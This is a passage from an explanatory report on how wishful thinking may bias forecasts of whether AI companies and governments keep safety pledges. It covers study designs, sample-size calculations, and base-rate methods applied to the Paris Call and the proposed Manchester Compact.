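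Forecasts can also fail because circumstances changed after people made them. In 2023 it was reasonable to think that governments might soon write safety frameworks into law, which would have given companies a reason to take their own frameworks seriously. A change in politics or a sudden push from a competitor can make many forecasts wrong at once, but it can't explain why supporters were more optimistic than everyone else before it happened.

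Asking the same people again every few months would help separate wishful thinking from errors caused by unexpected political change. If a political change caused the errors, forecasts for promises due before it should be only slightly too high, if at all, and forecasts for the rest should drop soon after the news. Supporters who lowered their forecasts more slowly than others with the same information would be more likely to be engaging in wishful thinking. Surprises don't fully excuse overprediction, though, because good forecasters allow for them. Some surprises are also pleasant, such as Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training, so someone surprised only by bad news over a long enough period has been too optimistic.

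### Critics who want to be right

A gap between supporters' and critics' forecasts doesn't show which group is biased. Critics may want companies to break their promises because that would strengthen the case for laws, or because they have publicly called the promises worthless. Critics can also have other wishes that conflict with these. Oliver Habryka wanted Anthropic to pause but doubted that it would, so if any wish lowered his forecast, it was more likely a wish to be right than a wish for Anthropic not to pause.

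The survey therefore needs a group of people who don't much care what happens. If critics' forecasts are well below this group's and supporters' forecasts are close to it, the critics' forecasts are the ones that need explaining. A researcher could also compare a critic's forecasts for promises they publicly dismissed with their forecasts for similar promises they never discussed. A better test, adapted from Little and Nunnari, would randomly assign people to write a short argument that the company will keep its word or that it will break it, then ask for a private forecast. This would show whether taking a side is enough to change what people expect.

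Concern for reputation can distort forecasts even when forecasters have no preference about the outcome. Kay and colleagues' draft mentions a 1999 study by Laster and others, which found that economic forecasters whose pay depended most on publicity strayed furthest from the consensus. AI commentators have a similar incentive, since few people will remember a forecast of 55%. It should push some commentators toward extreme optimism and others toward extreme pessimism, and it should weaken when nobody will see the forecast.

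### What people remember predicting

Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was once you know what happened. Krizan and Windschitl note that there are good explanations of the main findings that don't involve wishes. Wishes may still add to the bias. Little and Nunnari cite several experiments in which people were better at remembering pleasant information, such as a good result on an intelligence test or a successful investment. A critic who gave Anthropic a 30% chance of pausing might therefore sincerely recall having said 5%.

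To find out when a disagreement arose, researchers can record people's forecasts and later ask them what they predicted. If supporters and critics remember different forecasts but recorded similar ones, the disagreement arose afterward. Few critics had such records, so it was hard to settle who had foreseen the change to Anthropic's policy.

Memory also affects which promises people discuss, which can make accurate forecasts look like overprediction. Imagine 100 promises, of which companies keep 50, and forecasters who correctly gave each one a 50% chance. Broken promises make better stories, so suppose that two years later people still talk about 40 of the broken ones and only 10 of the kept ones. Companies kept 20% of those 50 promises, so the average signed error is 0.5 − 0.2, or +0.30, even though the forecasters made no mistake. To avoid this, a researcher has to list all the promises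 before anyone knows how they turn out, and then follow every one.

Participants can also drop out. In Massey and colleagues' football study, nearly half of the 728 fans completed too few surveys to be included. The researchers compared these fans with those who stayed and found that the dropouts had picked their favorite team 70% of the time, and the others 69%. A study of AI governance commitments would need the same comparison, since disappointed supporters might be the first to stop answering.

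### A survey that needs no outcomes

The basic study would ask many people to forecast the same list of promises and fit this equation:

p_ij = a_j + b·V_i + c·K_i + error

Here p_ij is the probability that person i gives to promise j, V_i measures how much the person values cooperative governance, and K_i measures what the person knows. The starting level a_j accounts for everything about promise j that is the same for all forecasters, such as how difficult it is and who made it. The coefficient b is the difference in forecasts between people who have the same knowledge but differ by one unit of V. If V is 1 for supporters and 0 for everyone else, b is the difference between the forecasts of supporters and those of other people with the same knowledge.

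Whether the company keeps its promise is also the same for everyone. Subtracting the outcome o_j from both sides turns the forecasts into signed errors, but changes only the starting level:

p_ij − o_j = (a_j − o_j) + b·V_i + c·K_i + error

With forecasts of 75% and 65%, the signed errors are −0.25 and −0.35 if the company keeps its promise, and +0.75 and +0.65 if it doesn't. The errors differ by 0.10 either way, so a researcher can estimate b on the day people make their forecasts.

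Judging whether supporters are *more wrong* requires knowing the outcomes. With these forecasts, supporters will have the worse Brier score if companies keep fewer than 70% of the promises, because 70% is halfway between 65% and 75%. If companies keep more than 70%, supporters will have the better score, even if wishful thinking produced their extra 10 points.

Leaving out knowledge can badly distort b. Suppose supporters score 2 points higher than others on a quiz about broken promises, and each point lowers a person's forecast by 3 percentage points. Knowledge then lowers supporters' forecasts by 6 percentage points. If their forecasts are still 10 percentage points higher than others', the gap between people with equal knowledge is 16. But including knowledge can hide some of the bias, because desire may have led people to look for encouraging facts. The researcher should report b with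 and without K. If the two figures differ a lot, only an experiment can show why.

Duchin and Lee (2026), in *Forecasting in a Polarized World*, did something close to this survey with financial analysts. They used voter records to identify the party of each analyst and of the chief executives whose companies the analysts covered. They then compared analysts who forecast the same company's earnings in the same year, so the actual earnings were the same for each. Analysts from a different party than the chief executive gave forecasts up to 10% lower. A mismatch with the *previous* chief executive made no significant difference, so the company itself is unlikely to explain the gap.

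Lower forecasts from the mismatched analysts could mean that they were too gloomy or that the others were too hopeful, so Duchin and Lee compared the forecasts with actual earnings. They found that the mismatched analysts' errors were 12% to 15% larger and concluded that these analysts had been too gloomy. The evidence was weaker when they compared the same analyst's forecasts for different companies, because the difference in accuracy was no longer significant once they included only Democrats and Republicans.

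Even this careful comparison doesn't show that analysts wanted the other party's executives to fail. Duchin and Lee think the result could arise even if analysts didn't know an executive's party. Democrats and Republicans have different views of the economy, which could lead them to interpret the same remarks by an executive differently. Supporters and critics of AI governance could likewise differ, for instance over how much companies fear bad publicity. A positive b therefore shows a preference–expectation link but doesn't identify its cause.

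Researchers would narrow the possible causes of a wrong forecast by asking each person how much they want each promise to be kept. In the football study, a fan whose desire for a win rose by one standard deviation was about 5 percentage points more likely to predict a win. Comparing the same person's forecasts across promises removes the effect of anything constant about that person, such as a cheerful temperament or a habit of giving high numbers. The researcher should ask a random half of participants about desire before they forecast and the rest afterward. Massey and colleagues found that asking about desire made no difference to fans' optimism, but Russo and Corbin's baseball study suggests that the order can matter.

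### Giving people a stake

To show that desire causes higher forecasts, researchers have to change what people want without changing what they know. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* that two common experiments fail to do this. In one, researchers describe the same study as having reached a welcome or an unwelcome conclusion. In the other, they attribute the same information to a friendly or an unfriendly political source. Both changes can affect more than a person's motives. If half of the participants heard that a safety group had praised Nvidia's pledge, and the other half heard that Nvidia's lobbyists had, the first group would have better evidence as well as a more welcome source.

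If a researcher assigns financial stakes by coin flip and tells participants so, they can't learn anything about Nvidia from their stake. The researcher could give everyone $20 and the same file. Half would lose $15 if Nvidia missed the auditor deadline, and the other half would lose $15 if Nvidia met it.

The threat of a loss may sway forecasts more than the prospect of a bonus. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments with 1,714 people, who had to identify patterns. They were less likely to correctly identify patterns that could lead to an electric shock or a loss of money. The effect was stronger when the patterns were ambiguous, and it disappeared when people stood to gain money instead of losing it. The prospect of winning did sway people in the card experiments, so gains may matter for some tasks. But if a researcher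 offered only a bonus and found no effect, that would be weak evidence against desirability bias. The stronger effect for ambiguous patterns is another reason to choose promises that could easily be either kept or broken.

Paying people for accuracy when they also have a stake in the outcome gives them a reason to hedge. Someone who will lose $15 if Nvidia misses the deadline can give a low probability of Nvidia meeting it, and then collect a larger accuracy prize if it doesn't. This hedging could be mistaken for pessimism. The researcher can remove the incentive by paying out only the stake or the accuracy prize, chosen at random at the end.

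The experiment could also show how desire affects forecasts if some participants learned their stake before reading the file and others afterward. If the stake shifts forecasts more when participants learn it beforehand, desire probably affects how they read the evidence. An equal shift in both groups would suggest that participants may just be adjusting their answer at the end.

### Promises that supporters would rather see broken

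Paying people to want an outcome can't reproduce the hopes of committed supporters, but a researcher can study those hopes by including promises the supporters would dislike seeing kept. Suppose a company promises to hire a safety auditor by June and to give investors a much more powerful model by the same date. Many supporters of cooperative governance would welcome the auditor and dread the model. If they simply trust companies to keep their promises, they should give higher forecasts than other people for both. If their wishes affect their forecasts, they should give higher forecasts than other people for the auditor and lower ones for the model.

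Both causes can contribute to the gap, and simple arithmetic can separate them. Let t be the part of the gap that comes from general trust in companies, and d the part that changes direction with desire. The gap is t + d for welcome promises and t − d for unwelcome ones. If supporters' forecasts are 10 points above everyone else's on the auditor promise, which they welcome, and 4 points above on the model promise, which they don't, t is 7 and d is 3. A survey covering only the auditor promise would have suggested a bias of 10 points instead of 3.

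American politics offers natural examples, because each party's supporters reverse their hopes when the White House changes hands. Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026), in *Partisanship in Macro and (not in) Micro Expectations*, examined surveys covering 12 presidential elections since 1980. When the presidency changed parties, households' expectations for the economy reversed sharply along party lines, but their expectations for their own finances and jobs did not. A fixed trait such as cheerfulness can't explain the reversal, but a sincere belief that one's own party manages the economy better could. People also have much better evidence about their own finances than about the country's, which could explain why their personal expectations didn't reverse.

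The professional economists discussed on Marginal Revolution don't fit the simplest version of wishful thinking. In the early draft, which covered three presidents, Republican and Democratic economists gave almost the same growth forecasts under Barack Obama. Nearly all of the 0.4 percentage point difference came from years with a Republican president. In the notation above, t + d is 0.4 under Republicans and t − d is about zero under Obama, so t and d are both about 0.2. Half of the gap could then be general Republican optimism about growth. Democrats may instead have been unusually gloomy about Republican presidents, which this arithmetic can't rule out with so few presidents.

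Matched AI promises have a similar weakness. Supporters may believe that companies keep profitable promises and neglect costly ones. That belief would raise their forecasts for the promise about the powerful model relative to the one about the auditor, which would hide some of their wishful thinking. Researchers should choose pairs of promises that cost the company about the same to keep, and should ask participants how much they want each outcome instead of guessing from their politics.

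### How many people

The number of people needed depends on the size of the gap and on how widely forecasts vary. Assume a gap of 10 points and a standard deviation of 25 points within each group, which would be typical if many people answered between 40% and 90%. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people per group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 10² ≈ 98

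The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The formula gives 98 supporters and 98 others for the survey, and 98 people for each stake in the experiment. Halving the gap quadruples n. A 5-point gap would need about 390 people per group, and a 3-point gap almost 1,100. Stakes of $15 may well produce effects this small, so the experiment should be larger than the survey.

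Asking each person about several promises reduces the number of people needed. If everyone forecasts ten promises, and one person's answers to any two of them correlate at 0.3 after allowing for differences between promises, fewer than 40 people per group would be enough to detect the 10-point gap. Controlling for knowledge can increase the number needed. If V and K correlate at 0.5, because supporters follow the subject more closely, the survey could need about a third more people to separate their effects.

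The researcher should also randomly vary the type of question, asking some participants whether Nvidia will meet its deadline and others for the probability that it will. With only yes-or-no questions, the researcher might mistake wishful guesses for wishful probabilities. The probability scale should run from 0% to 100%. Park and colleagues note that overconfidence researchers often ask for a prediction and then offer a scale from 50% to 100%, on the assumption that nobody would predict something they thought unlikely, but many of Milkov's petroleum experts did.

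To compare the two types of answer, the researcher could measure the share of people who say "yes" and the share who give a probability above 50%. If the stake changes the first share by 20 percentage points and the second by 5, detecting that 15-point difference with the same 80% chance would take about 350 people in each of four groups, or 1,400 in all. This comparison is the most expensive in the study, so a researcher with little money should drop it and ask only for probabilities.

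### How many promises

More participants won't help with the question of whether forecasts are too high, because they are all forecasting the same events. If companies keep half of 30 independent promises, the standard error of the share kept is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09

or about 9 percentage points, even with a million forecasters. Thirty promises are therefore enough to show that an average forecast of 75% is too high, but not that one of 65% is. To show that supporters were the less accurate group in the earlier example, the researcher would have to show that companies keep fewer than 70% of such promises. With half of 30 kept, the result is 20 points below that threshold, or about 2.2 standard errors, so the study could just about do it.

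That calculation assumes the promises are independent, but real promises aren't, because a company that stops caring about safety may break several for the same reason. If six companies made five promises each, and outcomes within a company correlate at 0.3, the usual correction divides the 30 promises by 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3, or 2.2, which leaves the equivalent of about 14 independent promises. The standard error rises to about 14 points, and the supporters' lower accuracy is no longer distinguishable from chance.

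A shock to the whole industry is a bigger problem. All the companies face the same government and compete for the same customers, so the outcomes of their promises may be correlated. If the correlation between every pair is just 0.1, the 30 promises provide about as much information as eight independent ones, and the standard error is 18 percentage points. Adding more promises from the same companies in the same year would barely help. The researcher would do better to spread the deadlines over several years and include more companies, even if that means fewer promises from each.

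### Results for and against desirability bias

Researchers should decide in advance what each result would mean, because hopes can affect how people interpret a study as easily as how they interpret a pledge.

| Result | What it would suggest about desire |
|---|---|
| Randomly assigned stakes raise stated probabilities | Strong evidence that wishes can change forecasts of AI promises |
| Stakes change yes-or-no answers but not probabilities | People guess hopefully but judge the odds soberly |
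| Supporters forecast more compliance than others when they welcome it and less when they don't | Evidence for desire, though different beliefs about companies could contribute |
| Supporters forecast more compliance in both cases, by the same amount | Evidence against desire; they probably trust companies more |
| The gap disappears when everyone has the same facts and resolution criteria | Evidence against desire as a direct cause, though it may have influenced what people read |
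| The gap appears only in public forecasts | Evidence against desire; supporters are encouraging the companies |
| Everyone's forecasts are equally too high | Overprediction, with ignorance or a shared wish as possible causes |

Two findings together would make the strongest case for desirability bias. The first is that randomly giving forecasters a stake in whether a promise is kept changes the probabilities they assign, which would show that wishes can affect these forecasts. The second is that committed supporters assign higher probabilities than other forecasters to promises they want kept, and lower probabilities to promises they don't, which would show that their forecasts follow their own wishes. If companies then kept far fewer promises than supporters expected, the bias would also have made those supporters less accurate. If only the first finding held, wishes could still affect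 forecasts, but supporters' optimism would probably have another source.

A finding of no effect should be interpreted as carefully as a positive one, because the study may have been too small to detect a bias. With 98 people per group, the margin of error for the difference in average forecasts between two groups with different stakes is about 7 points either way. If the two averages were identical, the researcher could rule out a bias of 10 points but not one of 5. Even with identical averages, ruling out 5 points would take more than 190 people per group.

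## How to correct a forecast about a new pledge

A good way to forecast whether a company will keep a new pledge is to start with how often companies kept similar ones, then adjust for what is different this time. In forecasting tournaments, a short course in methods like this made people more accurate. But the organizers didn't measure what the forecasters wanted to happen, so the results don't show whether the course reduces wishful thinking or only other errors.

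### What made forecasters more accurate

The main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, when volunteers gave probabilities for 199 events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to different kinds of training, and to working alone or in online teams whose members shared news and criticized each other's reasoning. About 45 minutes of probability training taught one group to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. In the second year, the researchers also put the 60 best performers into five teams of "superforecasters".

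The table shows second-year Brier scores for forecasts made midway through the time a question was open. The researchers used a scale from 0 to 2, so the scores are halved here to match the scale used earlier, on which always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Group | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.195 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.18 |
| Team, no training | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.14 |
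| Superforecasters | 0.095 |

The training lowered the score by about 8% among people who worked alone, and teamwork lowered it by about 18% among people without training. The superforecasters did best by far, but the researchers had chosen them for their accuracy, so the table can't show how much working in elite teams helped. In the second year, trained teams scored slightly worse than untrained ones during the first week of a question, though this could be chance.

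*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that the training improved scores by 6% to 12% in each of four years. In the last year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to say which principles they had used. When they had compared the event with similar past cases, their average Brier score was 0.17, against 0.42 for all forecasts with at least one box ticked. This is the best evidence for using base rates, but it is only a correlation. Forecasters chose when to make comparisons, and may have done so mostly on questions that past cases made easy.

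In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) estimate that training and teamwork each improved accuracy by roughly 10%, while a better statistical method of combining forecasts improved it by 35% over simple averaging. The method moves the average further from 50%. If several people have different reasons to think an event is likely, their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, so the simple average is too close to 50%.

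### Wishful thinking was not part of the test

Two later analyses of the tournaments separate bias, which pushes forecasts consistently too high or too low, from noise, which scatters them at random. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) found that training, teamwork and elite teams all worked mainly by reducing noise, although the training was designed to reduce biases. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging also reduces almost only noise, while prediction markets and some of the more complex methods reduced bias too.

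In the 2022 analysis, "bias" means overestimating or underestimating the chance that the status quo will change, which is different from wishful thinking. A group could show no bias even if everyone in it was wishful, because opposite wishes could cancel out, as they do among voters. Similarly, *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* reports that training and teams together cut overconfidence from 3% to 1%, but people can be overconfident about outcomes they don't care about.

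Pushing an average forecast away from 50% could increase the bias from a shared wish. Suppose forecasters would average 60% without the wish, but the wish raises their average to 75%. Squaring the odds turns 60% into 69% and 75% into 90%, so the wish adds 21 percentage points instead of 15.

Paying people for accuracy did little to reduce desirability bias, but asking which outcome is more likely, instead of what will happen, reduced it in some experiments. Warning people about the bias probably isn't enough. Chang and colleagues' review of earlier research concludes that telling people about a bias does less than giving them a procedure, such as considering the opposite. A supporter of a pledge could ask what probability they would give if a company they disliked had made the same promise. This is a sensible check, but nobody seems to have tested it on AI pledges.

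### Writing a question about the Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026 is a hard pledge to forecast because a company that changes nothing could plausibly say it has complied. The pledge asks developers to support independent testing only "where appropriate", sets no deadline, and adds that the testing should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements".

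A pledge's text and list of signers can change after it is published. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, and states that the declaration is still open to new endorsements. The list that Government.nl published a day later adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The Dutch copy also adds "verification" to the declaration's urgent priorities. Anyone writing a forecasting question about a pledge should save a dated copy of its text and list of signers.

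A usable question might be: "Will the company's most capable new model undergo independent testing for dangerous capabilities before release?" It would need rules such as these:

- **Companies:** the ten on the list of November 9, 2026.
- **Model:** the most capable general-purpose model that the company releases between January 1 and September 30, 2027. If it releases none, the question is void for that company.
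- **Evaluator:** a government institute or any other organization that the company doesn't control. Paid contractors count.
- **Evidence:** a document published by December 31, 2027, that names the evaluator and at least one danger it tested for. A mention of "external experts" is not enough.
- **Judges:** two people who haven't seen the forecasts, and a third if they disagree.

These rules replace "where appropriate" with something a judge can check, but a company could keep its promise and still get a "no" if it had a good reason to think testing inappropriate or arranged a test that nobody disclosed. A "yes" wouldn't show that the Paris Call had any effect, because the company might have arranged the test anyway.

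Other parts of the declaration have fewer loopholes. The signers agreed to create a public repository for sharing material such as testing tools and results, and a judge could easily check whether one exists by a given date. Developers also promised mechanisms to shut down their models, including during training, but outsiders would have trouble checking those.

### From a base rate to a forecast

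One possible base rate comes from the Seoul summit, where 6 of the 16 original signers fulfilled every component of their commitments on time. With so few cases, it is safer to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

(6 + 1) / (16 + 2) = 7/18, or about 39%

This adjustment barely changes the raw rate of 37.5%, but it matters more in small samples. If none of three companies had kept a promise, the raw rate would be 0%, which is far too confident a forecast, and the adjusted rate would be 20%.

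The next step is to adjust for differences between the Seoul commitments and the new question. This is easier with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 7/18 means odds of 7/11, or 0.64. For two of the companies that signed in Paris, the table shows those odds multiplied by a number for each difference. The multipliers are rough judgments.

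| Consideration | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Cost of the promise | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Company's own record | × 4 | × 0.5 |
| Outside checking | × 1 | × 1 |
| Legal backing | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Final odds | 5.7 | 0.72 |
| Probability | 85% | 42% |

A single outside test takes less work than everything the companies promised in Seoul, which raises the odds that the signers will keep the new pledge. The increase is limited because testing can delay a release, and Stanciuc reports that Google and Meta, which compete with the signers, did not sign. OpenAI had the best score on the White House commitments, while Mistral still hadn't published its promised safety framework ten months after the deadline. Outside checking doesn't change the odds, because neither pledge created a body to check compliance. Legal backing raises them a little, for reasons explained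 below.

A different base rate can change the forecast considerably. The next table keeps the other multipliers but applies the cost multiplier only in the first and last rows, where companies had promised more than a single outside test.

| Starting point | Kept | Adjusted base rate | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulfill every Seoul component on time | 6 of 16 | 39% | 85% | 42% |
| Have outside experts look for dangers | 8 of 16 | 50% | 86% | 43% |
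| Let the British government test models before release | 1 of 4 | 33% | 75% | 27% |
| Test for every risk on the White House list | 2 of 16 | 17% | 64% | 18% |

The first two rows agree closely, but this is partly luck, because the multiplier for cost was a guess. The third row is closest to the question, because it also concerns testing before release, but it rests on press reports about four companies. The last row counts some evidence twice, because OpenAI is one of the two companies that succeeded, and its record then raises its odds again. A forecaster might reasonably settle on about 80% for OpenAI and 35% for Mistral.

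Wishful thinking can still bias the choice of multipliers. If a supporter decides that Mistral's record shouldn't count against it and changes the 0.5 to 1, the forecast rises from 42% to 59%. Forecasters can limit this by writing down each multiplier and the reason for it before calculating the forecast, though this precaution is also untested.

One company's outcome won't show whether the method was good. Mellers and colleagues describe a question about whether a clash in the South or East China Sea would kill a civilian by the end of 2011. Their best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their forecasts as the months passed without incident. In December, a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone, although they did better overall.

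### When a law requires the same thing

Some promises that were once voluntary are now partly law. SB 53, the California law that made safety frameworks compulsory in January 2026, also makes large developers disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing each new model. But it doesn't require them to use outside evaluators, so a company can comply by reporting that it used none.

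The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and report serious incidents, but it lets developers do the testing themselves. Companies may also sign a code of practice to help show that they comply with the act. The code calls for independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI and Mistral have signed it. The law therefore gives the testing promise in the Paris Call some support, but much less than a direct requirement would, so the multiplier above is only 1.5.

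Legal backing matters much more for a promise to publish a safety framework. The 60% of Seoul signers that had published one by December 2025 did so before California's law took effect, so that figure is too low for a company the law now covers. Suppose the law covers six of ten companies, and each of those six has a 95% chance of publishing, while each of the other four has a 39% chance. The average is 73%, which is too low for the six and too high for the other four. A forecaster should therefore use a separate base rate for each group. Researchers studying wishful thinking should also separate the groups, because a supporter who expects companies to obey a law isn't necessarily thinking wishfully.

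A pledge can also gain legal force without a new law. Wildeford points out in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often judge negligence by what similar companies do. If most developers arrange outside tests, one that doesn't could find it harder to defend itself after an accident. But a pledge may never gain that force if companies abandon it before it becomes standard practice. Wildeford notes that Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance and officially dropped the promise in 2025.

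### The cost of doubting every promise

Giving every new pledge a low probability because others were broken can be as inaccurate as trusting them all. The table shows the expected Brier scores of three forecasters on a hypothetical set of pledges. Half are easy, each with a 95% chance of being kept, and half are hard, each with a 20% chance.

| Forecast | Easy promises | Hard promises | Average |
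|---|---|---|---|
| 39% for every promise | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| 75% for every promise | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.28 |
| 95% for easy ones, 20% for hard ones | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The skeptic and the optimist do equally badly overall, and both would do much better if they considered how hard each promise is for the company to keep. Easy promises are common. For example, all 16 companies that made the White House commitments described what their models could do, so a forecaster who gave each company a 39% chance of doing this would have been far too pessimistic about all of them.

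Subtracting a fixed amount to correct for hope has the same problem. Nobody knows how large the amount should be, and some supporters may already be too pessimistic. If hope hasn't affected someone's estimate of 60%, taking off 10 points makes it worse. It is safer to rebuild the forecast from a base rate and see whether the result differs.

### Forecasting the Manchester Compact before anyone signs

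Forecasters rarely record their expectations before a pledge exists, but they can do so for the proposed Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out Prime Minister Andy Burnham's plan for a G20 agreement on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency. Burnham wants humans to be able to step in when AI goes wrong, developers to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts to check how developers manage those risks, and the public to be confident that AI is a force for good.

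The Compact probably won't have a British law behind it at first. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces dedicated legislation. Forecasters still have time to prepare good questions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the leaders' summit is in November 2027, although Burnham said the world couldn't wait until then to act. Other pledges take less time to agree. LaCasse reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development, about two months after negotiations began.

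Researchers could collect forecasts now, after Britain's AI Security Institute publishes the draft standards it has promised, and again when the text of the proposed G20 compact is final but unsigned. They should ask separately whether the G20 will agree on the compact and whether members will keep particular promises if it does. They could turn the plans for incident reporting and independent checks into clear questions with dates, but no judge could determine whether the public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

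Supporters and critics could write the questions together. Tetlock and colleagues recommend that rival camps agree on a test before they know the result, because people whose predictions fail often say that the event almost happened or still will. If both sides had agreed that a government must have a working system for reporting incidents by the end of 2028 to keep its pledge, neither could easily make those excuses.

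Early forecasts would also help detect wishful thinking. Suppose a supporter says in October 2027 that Britain has a 60% chance of keeping a promise if it signs. Britain then signs the expected text alongside the expected countries. The supporter has learned almost nothing about what Britain would do after signing, so the forecast should stay close to 60%. If supporters' forecasts jump to 80% after the ceremony while other people's barely move, excitement is a more likely cause than evidence.
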